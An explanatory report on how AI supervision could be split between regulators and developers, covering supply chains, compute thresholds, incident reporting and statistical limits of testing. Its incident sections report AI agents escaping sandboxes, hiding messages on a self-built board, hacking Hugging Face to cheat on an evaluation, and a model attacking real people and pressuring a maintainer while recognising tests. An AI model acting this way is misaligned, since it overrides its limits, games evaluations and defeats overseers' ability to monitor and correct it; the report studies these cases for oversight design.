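# Dividing the supervision of AI between regulators and developers

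## What is there to supervise, and who could do it?

Supervising artificial intelligence means setting safety rules for AI systems, checking that companies follow them, and stepping in when a system turns out to be dangerous. Until 2025, the companies that build the most capable models did most of this work themselves, under voluntary promises. The European Union and a few US states have since turned some of those promises into legal duties. People still disagree about how much more a public regulator could take on and what has to stay with the companies. An AI product usually passes through several organisations before it reaches anyone it could harm, so the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing who is involved.

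### From the developer to the hospital ward

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. A software firm pays for access to the model and builds a clinical assistant on it. The firm writes the assistant's standing instructions, connects it to patient records and sells the result as a tool that summarises a patient's notes and suggests drug doses. A hospital buys the tool, and its doctors use it on the wards.

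The company that trained the model is the developer. The software firm is a downstream company, meaning one that adapts someone else's model or builds a product on it. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and the doctors are users. The patients have no say at any stage, though they are the ones hurt if the system fails. Regulators are public bodies with legal power over some of these organisations. For example, a health authority might oversee the hospital while a separate AI office oversees the developer. Auditors, who may be the company's own staff or outsiders, examine how a model performs or whether a company follows its rules and procedures.

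Legal texts divide the chain a little differently. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops or commissions an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under their own name, so the developer and the software firm are both providers. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur also lists the Act's term "downstream provider" for a company that builds a model into a system, even when the model is its own, so a developer that sells its own chatbot is both a provider and a downstream provider.

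Suppose the assistant suggests ten times the right dose for a child because the ward's notes left out the unit and the model filled in the wrong one. The developer's testers had seen the model guess at missing units. The software firm had tried the assistant only on adult records. The nurses knew that their ward often left units out, but didn't know that this affected the software.

The case is made up, but it follows a familiar pattern. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain that no single party controls from end to end, in which the organisations that customise a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer but work closest to where harm occurs. Users understand best what they want from the system, but may not know about failures that someone further up the chain has already found. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the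 EU AI Act, finds much the same split and warns that software suppliers have in some settings made end users responsible for managing risks they had little practical control over.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that each party handle the tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act, or much more than the others have. Developers should also give the companies that build on their models the information they need, and those companies should ask for more when they need it. In the hospital case, the developer would have had to report the guessing, and the software firm to ask about it and test the assistant on children's notes. Advance testing would not have caught everything, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites a medical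 study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

### Five jobs

Somebody has to write the safety standard for the clinical assistant and for the model underneath it. The standard must set out which errors are tolerable, which tests count, and what the developer must rule out before anyone builds on the model. Somebody then has to examine the company. A compliance check tests whether the company follows its own rules, so a company with very weak rules can pass one every year. An adequacy check tests whether the rules are good enough.

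*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulatory design, argues that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules themselves, because their expertise and information are limited. Companies would then do much of the drafting, subject to the regulator's judgement.

The hospital example involves three release decisions. The developer decides whether to offer the model, the software firm decides whether to sell the assistant, and the hospital decides whether to use it on the wards. A government could demand a say in any of them. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February 2026, there was no established way to validate a developer's own decision, before release, that a risk was acceptable.

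A say over release would still not cover some of the danger, because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. Stan (2026) recounts in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation.

Stopping a system is a separate job from approving it. The hospital can switch the assistant off on its own wards, and the software firm can withdraw it from all its customers. The developer can cut off access to the model, which would disable every product that depends on it, even those that work well. A regulator can order any of this but usually needs one of the companies to carry it out. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the developer cannot shut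 off copies that people have already downloaded. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, includes recall orders because a developer may tolerate more risk than the regulator and may profit from keeping an unsafe model in use.

The last part is paying for the harm. The child's parents could in principle sue the hospital, the software firm or the developer, but their success is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three reasons: injuries are difficult to trace to a particular design choice, companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk, and several parties share responsibility.

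A government need not give all five jobs to the same body. It could write the standard and leave the checking to private auditors, or let companies write the standard and keep enforcement for itself. A court could make a developer pay damages over a release that a regulator had approved. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies set, monitor and enforce the rules for AI companies, and that companies that take part successfully receive something close to a government certificate.

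### Developers know more, regulators can compel

The main difficulty in dividing the supervision of AI is that developers have the knowledge and regulators have the legal authority. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that there are legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and the security of the model, but adds that secrecy can also hide bad practice. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work to check, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs were on course to pass $1 billion by 2027. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, so an outside researcher may be studying a model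 that its developer has already surpassed.

The developer knows the most about a model but also gains from releasing it. A developer that delays for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who never bought the product. So someone without a stake in the sale needs to review the company's judgement that a model is ready.

A regulator has no such stake, and it can demand documents, impose fines and forbid things. But it tends to lack staff and timely information. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office...*. The office was expected to add about 40 posts during 2027, shared between the advanced models unit and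 the compliance unit, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

More staff and documents would narrow the gap but not close it, because developers do not fully understand their models either. They cannot always predict what a model will do after training, and they cannot give the numerical guarantees against specific failures that are common in mature safety-critical industries.

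The files also leave out companies' judgements. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that a company decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Companies do not have to disclose these as decisions, so a regulator may receive accurate test results and still not see why the company thought them good enough. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to choose.

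Regulators also have a timing problem, because models improve from month to month and a major law takes years. Policymakers who act early may write a useless rule, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public unprotected.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025, over three rounds in which participants saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. The panel assigned the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, because those best able to reduce a risk are not the ones who suffer most if they fail to. The ratings are opinions about who should act, and do not settle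 how developers and governments should split the work.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and licensing

Under self-regulation, companies write their own safety rules, check their own compliance and decide whether to release their models. This gives the work to the people who know the models best, but it does nothing to reduce the incentive to cut corners. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and detailed proposal for governing the most capable models, concluded that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient, though it could develop methods and institutions that a later law could use.

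Under licensing, a company may not train or release a model until a public authority has approved it. *Certified Safe* presents approval as an answer to the knowledge gap between regulators and developers, since a developer that wants a certificate has a reason to hand over safety information. Licensing moves the burden of proof to the company, but the authority must still tell good safety arguments from bad ones, which takes expertise it is short of.

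In co-regulation, the law sets the duty, industry helps to write the detailed rules, and the state enforces them, as with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. California's approach is similar. As described in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, the law lets companies design their safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, and it empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The obvious danger is capture, in which a regulator that depends on an industry for information comes to adopt the industry's views. *From Principles to Rules* recommends close cooperation with developers but also warns about capture.

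### Frontier models, compute thresholds and safety frameworks

The new laws mainly target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Capability is hard to measure in a way that would hold up in court, so lawmakers use the amount of computation that went into training as a stand-in. They set a compute threshold, a total number of arithmetic operations above which a law applies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 and counts any later training the developer adds to the original run. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25, a tenth as much, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below it.

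These totals count the operations used in a training run, however fast they are performed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the 10^26 threshold, and 100,000 such chips would take less than twelve days, but both runs would cross it after the same number of operations.

The number of models covered depends heavily on the computation threshold chosen. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, cites estimates from May 2026 that put three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Training computation is also a rough measure, and *Recital 111* of the AI Act calls it only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Developers can now improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers a question, which a training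 total does not include.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk makes it act, and what it then does. The threshold for "severe" is high. SB 53 addresses the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, through routes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. The child's overdose falls far below that threshold, so it could still happen even if a frontier developer followed its safety framework fully. That leaves a large share of everyday harm to health regulators, product rules and the courts.

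Companies had safety frameworks before any law required them. In 2023 OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models, and governments at a safety summit in Britain signed a declaration in favour of policies based on risk. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies, by CSIS's count, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Binding rules followed in 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August, California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a similar law, in December. The California legislature explained in its bill that major developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The Commission could not enforce the EU's duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate model developers, order corrections and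 impose fines, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

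## What can a regulator find out about an AI system?

Regulators can request information about a model, as the AI Office did in August 2026. They can also read what a company publishes, test the model, search the company's records or question its staff. They may learn of problems from an incident report or a worried employee. The Hugging Face break-in is a useful case for comparing these sources because OpenAI has since published a detailed account of what its staff knew and when.

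### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the later activity to one of them, Internal Model 1. The model ran as many separate agents, copies that each work through a long task without a person directing every step. OpenAI kept them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and for many tasks gave them no internet access or means of communicating. But the agents could reach an internal server for installing software. On 12 May one of them left a note there for the others, and on 26 May an agent got onto the internet through the same server.

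An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' traffic took the server offline, and the security team rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the notes. The managers who handled the outage did not know that the agents had built a message board, so OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Their task was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. From 10 July, agents looking for answers broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, joined in.

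Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff linked the alarm to the break-in on 20 July, 55 days after an agent had first reached the internet. OpenAI disclosed the link publicly the next day.

### Documents and filings

A regulator can learn what a company has promised from its published documents, chiefly its safety framework. Companies often publish only a redacted version, as CSIS notes, and even a complete framework only describes plans. Nobody could have learned of the message board from OpenAI's framework. Anthropic had trouble that summer too, when its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026),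 a summary of press reports by the news site Bot Mutiny.

Confidential filings can include more detail because rivals will not read them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the state does not receive the underlying test data and that nobody independent verifies the summaries. A company that assesses its risks less thoroughly also has less to report. Even an honest filing in June might have left out the message board, since little of the story had reached OpenAI's managers by July.

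The EU's AI Office has been able to compel developers to hand over documents since 2 August 2026, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, but a regulator still has to know what to ask for. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let officials request code, data and trained parameters, but it has the same problem. Kwon and Casper object that officials would first have to know which companies to investigate, and that they would get no clue from a model used only within the company that built it.

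### Tests and logs

In the simplest test, the tester types requests into the ordinary interface as a customer would. This can prove that a model can do something dangerous or that its safeguards fail, and other testers can repeat it. A health regulator that typed in a few ward notes without units could have found that the clinical assistant was guessing at doses. But this kind of test can't prove that a model will never give a harmful answer, however many requests the tester tries.

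The model a developer sells may also differ greatly from the one its staff use. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request and keep for research. Internal models may have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing the company's code or starting a training run. A regulator that tested the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have learned little about Internal Model 1.

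An investigator with access to a model's internals and logs can look for the causes of its behaviour. OpenAI reviewed its models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. It found that during one training run agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training had rewarded them for it. An outsider could not have found this by chatting with the finished model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the finding as evidence that OpenAI may have inadvertently reinforced the behaviour behind the break-in.

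A search of the logs can still miss incidents, though. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so the outside review had helped before the reviewers read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had its model Claude read the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The search found no further case as serious as the four.

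### When a model recognises the test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, had its own incident that July. On the 28th, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cybersecurity test, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute had left internet access on, as was its normal practice then, and some of the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states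 that no real-world harm resulted.

The institute's researchers then rebuilt the scenario as a simulation and ran it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. UK AISI found that telling Mythos 5 outright that the target was a real, uninvolved person did not lower the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested.

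A regulator cannot tell from that last result alone whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognizing a test.

Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. Safe models always pass the test, and the test catches 90% of unsafe ones. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to about 2%. Now suppose that an unsafe model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It will then pass 82% of the time, and a pass lowers the regulator's estimate only from 20% to 17%.

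When a model suspects it is being tested, a failed test keeps much more of its value than a passed one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the developer objects that the model misbehaved only because it believed the people in the test were not real. The July incident supports this recommendation, since Mythos 5 reasoned that way about people who did exist. Reading the chain of thought helps to show whether a model suspects a test, but a model that gives invalid reasons for its actions is also harder to monitor this way.

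### Interviews, inspections and incident reports

Interviews can bring out knowledge that was never recorded. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the European Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during an investigation. At OpenAI in early July, an interviewer might have connected the message board to the outage by speaking to both the team that had seen the board and the managers handling the outage. But the interviewer would have needed luck or a tip, because nobody outside the company had any reason to ask.

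Regular inspections rely less on luck. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, where they can see monitoring data in real time. Kwon and Casper contrast this with AI law, where most duties to disclose begin when a company releases a model to outsiders.

Incident reporting shifts the burden from the regulator to the company, which has to come forward. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York added theirs later that year. The EU's AI Act itself requires only that these reports be made "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, while the voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines.

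| Rule | What happened | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
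| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These periods start when the company learns of the incident. If OpenAI's started on 20 July and the incident counted under every rule, a report would have been due in New York by 23 July, in Brussels by 25 July and in California by 4 August. OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before all three dates. A shorter deadline would not have affected the preceding 55 days. Arguably, the company "learned" of the problem in late May, when the internal team saw it, which would make any report very late.

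Early reports can also mislead. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model as "pre-release", and a week later clarified that it was a research prototype never intended for release. The events of May came out only in the technical report of 26 August. A regulator therefore needs follow-up reports, but SB 53 makes them optional. In the first report, a company need only give the date, briefly describe what happened, explain why the incident qualifies for reporting, and state whether internal use played a part.

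### Why the law reached the incident poorly

The state laws may not have required a report at all. California and New York law, and a similar bill that the Illinois legislature approved in 2026, define a critical safety incident in identical terms, with four categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, rule out three of them because they require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents may have met some of these conditions, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that the agents met all of them. They also object that the report is supposed to start an investigation, yet a company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive until someone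 has investigated.

The problem in EU law is instead that the definition of a "serious incident" may not cover the Hugging Face case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch for LawAI, traces this to how the AI Act was drafted. The drafters wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as a medical device, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the case, but no hardware broke, and lawyers appear to read "property" as physical objects.

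The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, does the same. Neither text binds a court, but Bastians and Herbosch find this wider reading of "serious incident" persuasive because reporting is meant to tell the regulator about dangers it cannot see for itself.

The Act may not have applied to the model at all. It exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet put on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a contained test and attacks real systems. Internal Model 1 was never going on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol was released on 9 July, after the agents had escaped and before they broke into Hugging Face.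 Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover Internal Model 1 as well. Whether the EU can demand a report may therefore depend on the release date of Sol, which played the smaller part in the incident.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but it filed no formal report on a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the lack of a formal report to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). For the reasons above, it is uncertain whether the law required one. The same uncertainty applies to the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews covered in October (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test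 over lab incidents*, 2026).

These defects reflect a general gap in how laws cover the internal use of AI. Kwon and Casper attribute this gap to AI regulation's origins in product law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger starts with the sale. The US federal bill of 2025 would be enforceable only against models that a company releases. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper read its exemption for scientific research narrowly, but no court had tested that reading when they wrote in early 2026. Even where a law applies, an internal model may change every week, with no launch date to serve as a natural time to check it.

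LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, has proposed changes to SB 53, which the governor's office has ordered state agencies to review. Companies would have to report any model that gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if no one is harmed. They would also have to report near misses, and the state could compel records and testimony. These triggers are easier to apply than "catastrophic risk" because they are observable events. If what happened in July 2026 happened again, the company would have to report it, provided it noticed.

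If a company decides that it doesn't have to report something, the regulator may depend on an employee to reveal it. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as McNeil reported, and SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation. The RAISE Act has no such protection. Whistleblowers are especially valuable for overseeing internal models because they can reveal things that no official knew to ask about. But a whistleblower has only a partial view, and must both recognize that something is wrong and be willing to risk their career. The OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' activity in May might not have thought it alarming.

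### How much can 36 people cover?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when Stan wrote about it in July 2026, and somewhat over 40 by a later count. According to McNeil, the Commission was also adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. CSIS cites estimates that about 18 models were above the EU's compute threshold in May 2026, which would give the unit roughly two people per model, or fewer if new versions and unreleased models are counted.

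A team of that size can read the filings, test a few models in depth and question a company after an incident, but it cannot monitor AI systems from day to day. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first pass flagged would have taken the team more than two and a half years, at one transcript a minute and 1,600 working hours per person a year. It would have to use AI for the reading, as Anthropic did, or rely on the company's own search and check samples of the results.

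The American and British centres do hands-on testing but depend more on developers' cooperation. By June 2026, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (called CAISSI by November), had agreements to examine unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order that month kept such access voluntary, according to CSIS. The UK institute has shown that a public body can do original research on how models fail. Its July incident showed that a body testing dangerous capabilities needs containment as strong as a developer's, as well as good testers.

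### Do compute thresholds still pick out the dangerous models?

A regulator with so few staff needs a quick way to decide where to look, and the compute threshold provides one, though it works less well than it did. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model is in use. As an example of the fourth, Ansari describes a capability that would need 10^26 training operations if the model answered in one pass, but might need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, if it reasoned at length or tried many times.

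OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort drove most of the Hugging Face incident, which a regulator could not have learned from the total compute used in training. OpenAI also describes Internal Model 1 as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so size alone would not have shown that it was the more dangerous of the two. SB 53's reporting duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public information does not confirm that Internal Model 1 exceeded that threshold.

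Ansari concludes that thresholds are still useful as a first screen and suggests also supervising models while they run. The basic technology for fifteen of twenty methods of doing so is already in commercial use, but the methods work well only when the company running the model cooperates. LawAI would keep the threshold to identify which companies the law covers, then require those companies to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including small ones and those still in training.

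## Which requirements for stable and controllable behaviour can a regulator enforce?

Stability and control are narrower goals than safety, and people can test for both. A law that only told companies to make their AI safe would give an inspector little to check. An AI system is stable if it behaves similarly on similar inputs, keeps doing so over long tasks, and doesn't change in unexpected ways after an update. It is controllable if it stays within the limits people set and they can correct and halt it.

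To test the clinical assistant for stability, an inspector could take 500 ward notes and rewrite each one in ways that shouldn't matter, such as changing the order of the lines or writing "milligrams" instead of "mg". The inspector would then count how often the suggested dose changed. Running the same notes again after an update would show whether it had changed the doses. Someone has to decide beforehand how much variation is acceptable, since language models often word the same answer differently from one run to the next. An assistant that always assumes milligrams when the unit is missing would do very well on this test, even though the assumption could be wrong.

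Long tasks are harder to test because small risks add up. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, a 5,000-step task will go wrong about 39% of the time. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, and that the agent's behaviour can drift as it interacts with other systems. A ten-minute test would have missed the behaviour OpenAI describes in one long-running model. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

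A regulator would need separate tests for whether an agent stays within its limits, accepts correction and stops when ordered. An inspector could block a route out of the agent's working environment and see whether the agent finds a way through, or change its instructions halfway through a task and see whether it follows the new ones. To test halting, the inspector would order a stop and time how long the model keeps producing output. A good halt test would also look for programs the agent has started elsewhere, because stopping the model doesn't by itself remove them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had their own code running on dozens of its servers.

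### Requirements on results, design and process

A regulator can require a certain result, such as a maximum failure rate, and let the company decide how to achieve it. It can instead require a particular design, or a process that the company must follow before it acts. A company could meet any of these requirements on paper without making its system much safer.

| Requirement | What an inspector would check | How a company could comply on paper only |
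|---|---|---|
| Results: maximum failure rate | New test cases that the company has not seen, with independent grading | Choose easy cases, or repeat the test and submit the best run |
| Design: halt mechanism | An unannounced halt of a job that the inspector picks | Demonstrate it on a prepared job while other jobs run outside it |
| Design: restricted network access | Attempts to get out from inside, through every service the model can reach | Block web browsing and leave other routes open |
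| Design: logs | Whether staff can reconstruct a past event from the logs alone | Record everything and read none of it |
| Design: human approval of certain actions | How many planted bad requests the approver stops | Ask for approval so often that staff click through |
| Process: risk assessment | Whether it ever changed a decision | Write it after making the decision |
| Process: safety case | The weakest step in the argument, and any evidence left out | Start from the conclusion and collect support for it |

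OpenAI agents have already got past the kind of restriction in the network row twice. An inspector who read OpenAI's design documents in May 2026 would have found the restriction in place, yet the agents got out through the software server. In September another OpenAI agent got out through the system that looks up internet addresses. The inspector would have needed to test these routes, or have someone test them, as well as read the documents.

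### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

A maximum failure rate seems to be the most direct requirement, because it concerns the harm itself. But verifying it takes a great many tests, because serious failures are rare.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

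With 3,000 tests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A system that handles a million tasks a day could therefore pass every test and still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out the higher figure. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million tests with no failures.

A pass mark of no failures in 3,000 tests would also treat some developers unfairly. A fairly good system that fails once in 10,000 tasks would be rejected about 26% of the time. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks would pass only 5% of the time, but if its developer could run 14 fresh sets of tests and submit the best, the developer would have about an even chance of getting a set with no failures. So the regulator would have to run the tests itself or make the developer register each run before starting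 it.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, that the grader notices every failure, and that the system stays the same after testing, but none of these assumptions holds in practice.

Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 30 patient cases, each worded in 100 ways. If the assistant treats every wording of a case alike, the inspector effectively has only 30 tests, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Or suppose that 1% of real tasks are of a type missing from the tests, such as children's notes without units, and that the assistant gets 5% of those wrong. At a million tasks a day, that is 500 daily failures that no number of passed tests on adult notes would reveal. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Strictly speaking, the count of passed tests also starts again from zero after an update, and the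 software firm can change the system as much as the developer can, by rewriting the standing instructions or connecting new records.

Random tests are also a poor guide to how often a system will fail when people are trying to make it fail, because those people search for the bad cases and then repeat them. A model that detects a test may behave differently during it, so finding no failures is even weaker evidence of reliability.

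A failure-rate requirement therefore suits common tasks with answers that a computer can check. A health regulator could plausibly test the clinical assistant on 100,000 notes, and if it found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to about 1 in 33,000. The requirement doesn't suit a rare disaster in a long task, such as an agent escaping its developer's control. If each test lasted a week, 10,000 agents running in parallel would take almost six years to complete 3 million tests.

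### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a requirement on results, but it sets no numerical threshold. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifetime. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. An inspector could compare that figure with the system's performance on a hospital's own notes. But the provider could choose a flattering measure, such as the share of all doses that are correct, which would hide a serious problem with the few doses for children.

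Article 14 is mainly a requirement on design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. An inspector can test the stop button, but it is much harder to check whether a tired doctor stays aware of automation bias.

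Neither article yet applied to these systems in December 2026. Under the original Act, they were to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety certification. The digital omnibus, a set of amendments the EU agreed in 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If the clinical assistant counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, the later date applies.

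The underlying model comes under different rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. A developer that signs the code must decide in advance how much of this risk it will accept, test the model, put safeguards in place and report the results to the AI Office. If the risk is too high, it must take further measures, which may include holding the model back. These requirements are mostly about process, and the code sets no maximum rate of escape attempts or time limit for a halt to work.

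OpenAI responded to these duties with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to match both the EU code and California's SB 53. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, two days after one of its research agents first got onto the internet. The framework covers loss of control, both in released models and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. That wording could cover Internal Model 1, but OpenAI would decide which cases count. An official who checked the framework against the code that week could have found every required heading, even though the agents were leaving notes for one another at the time.

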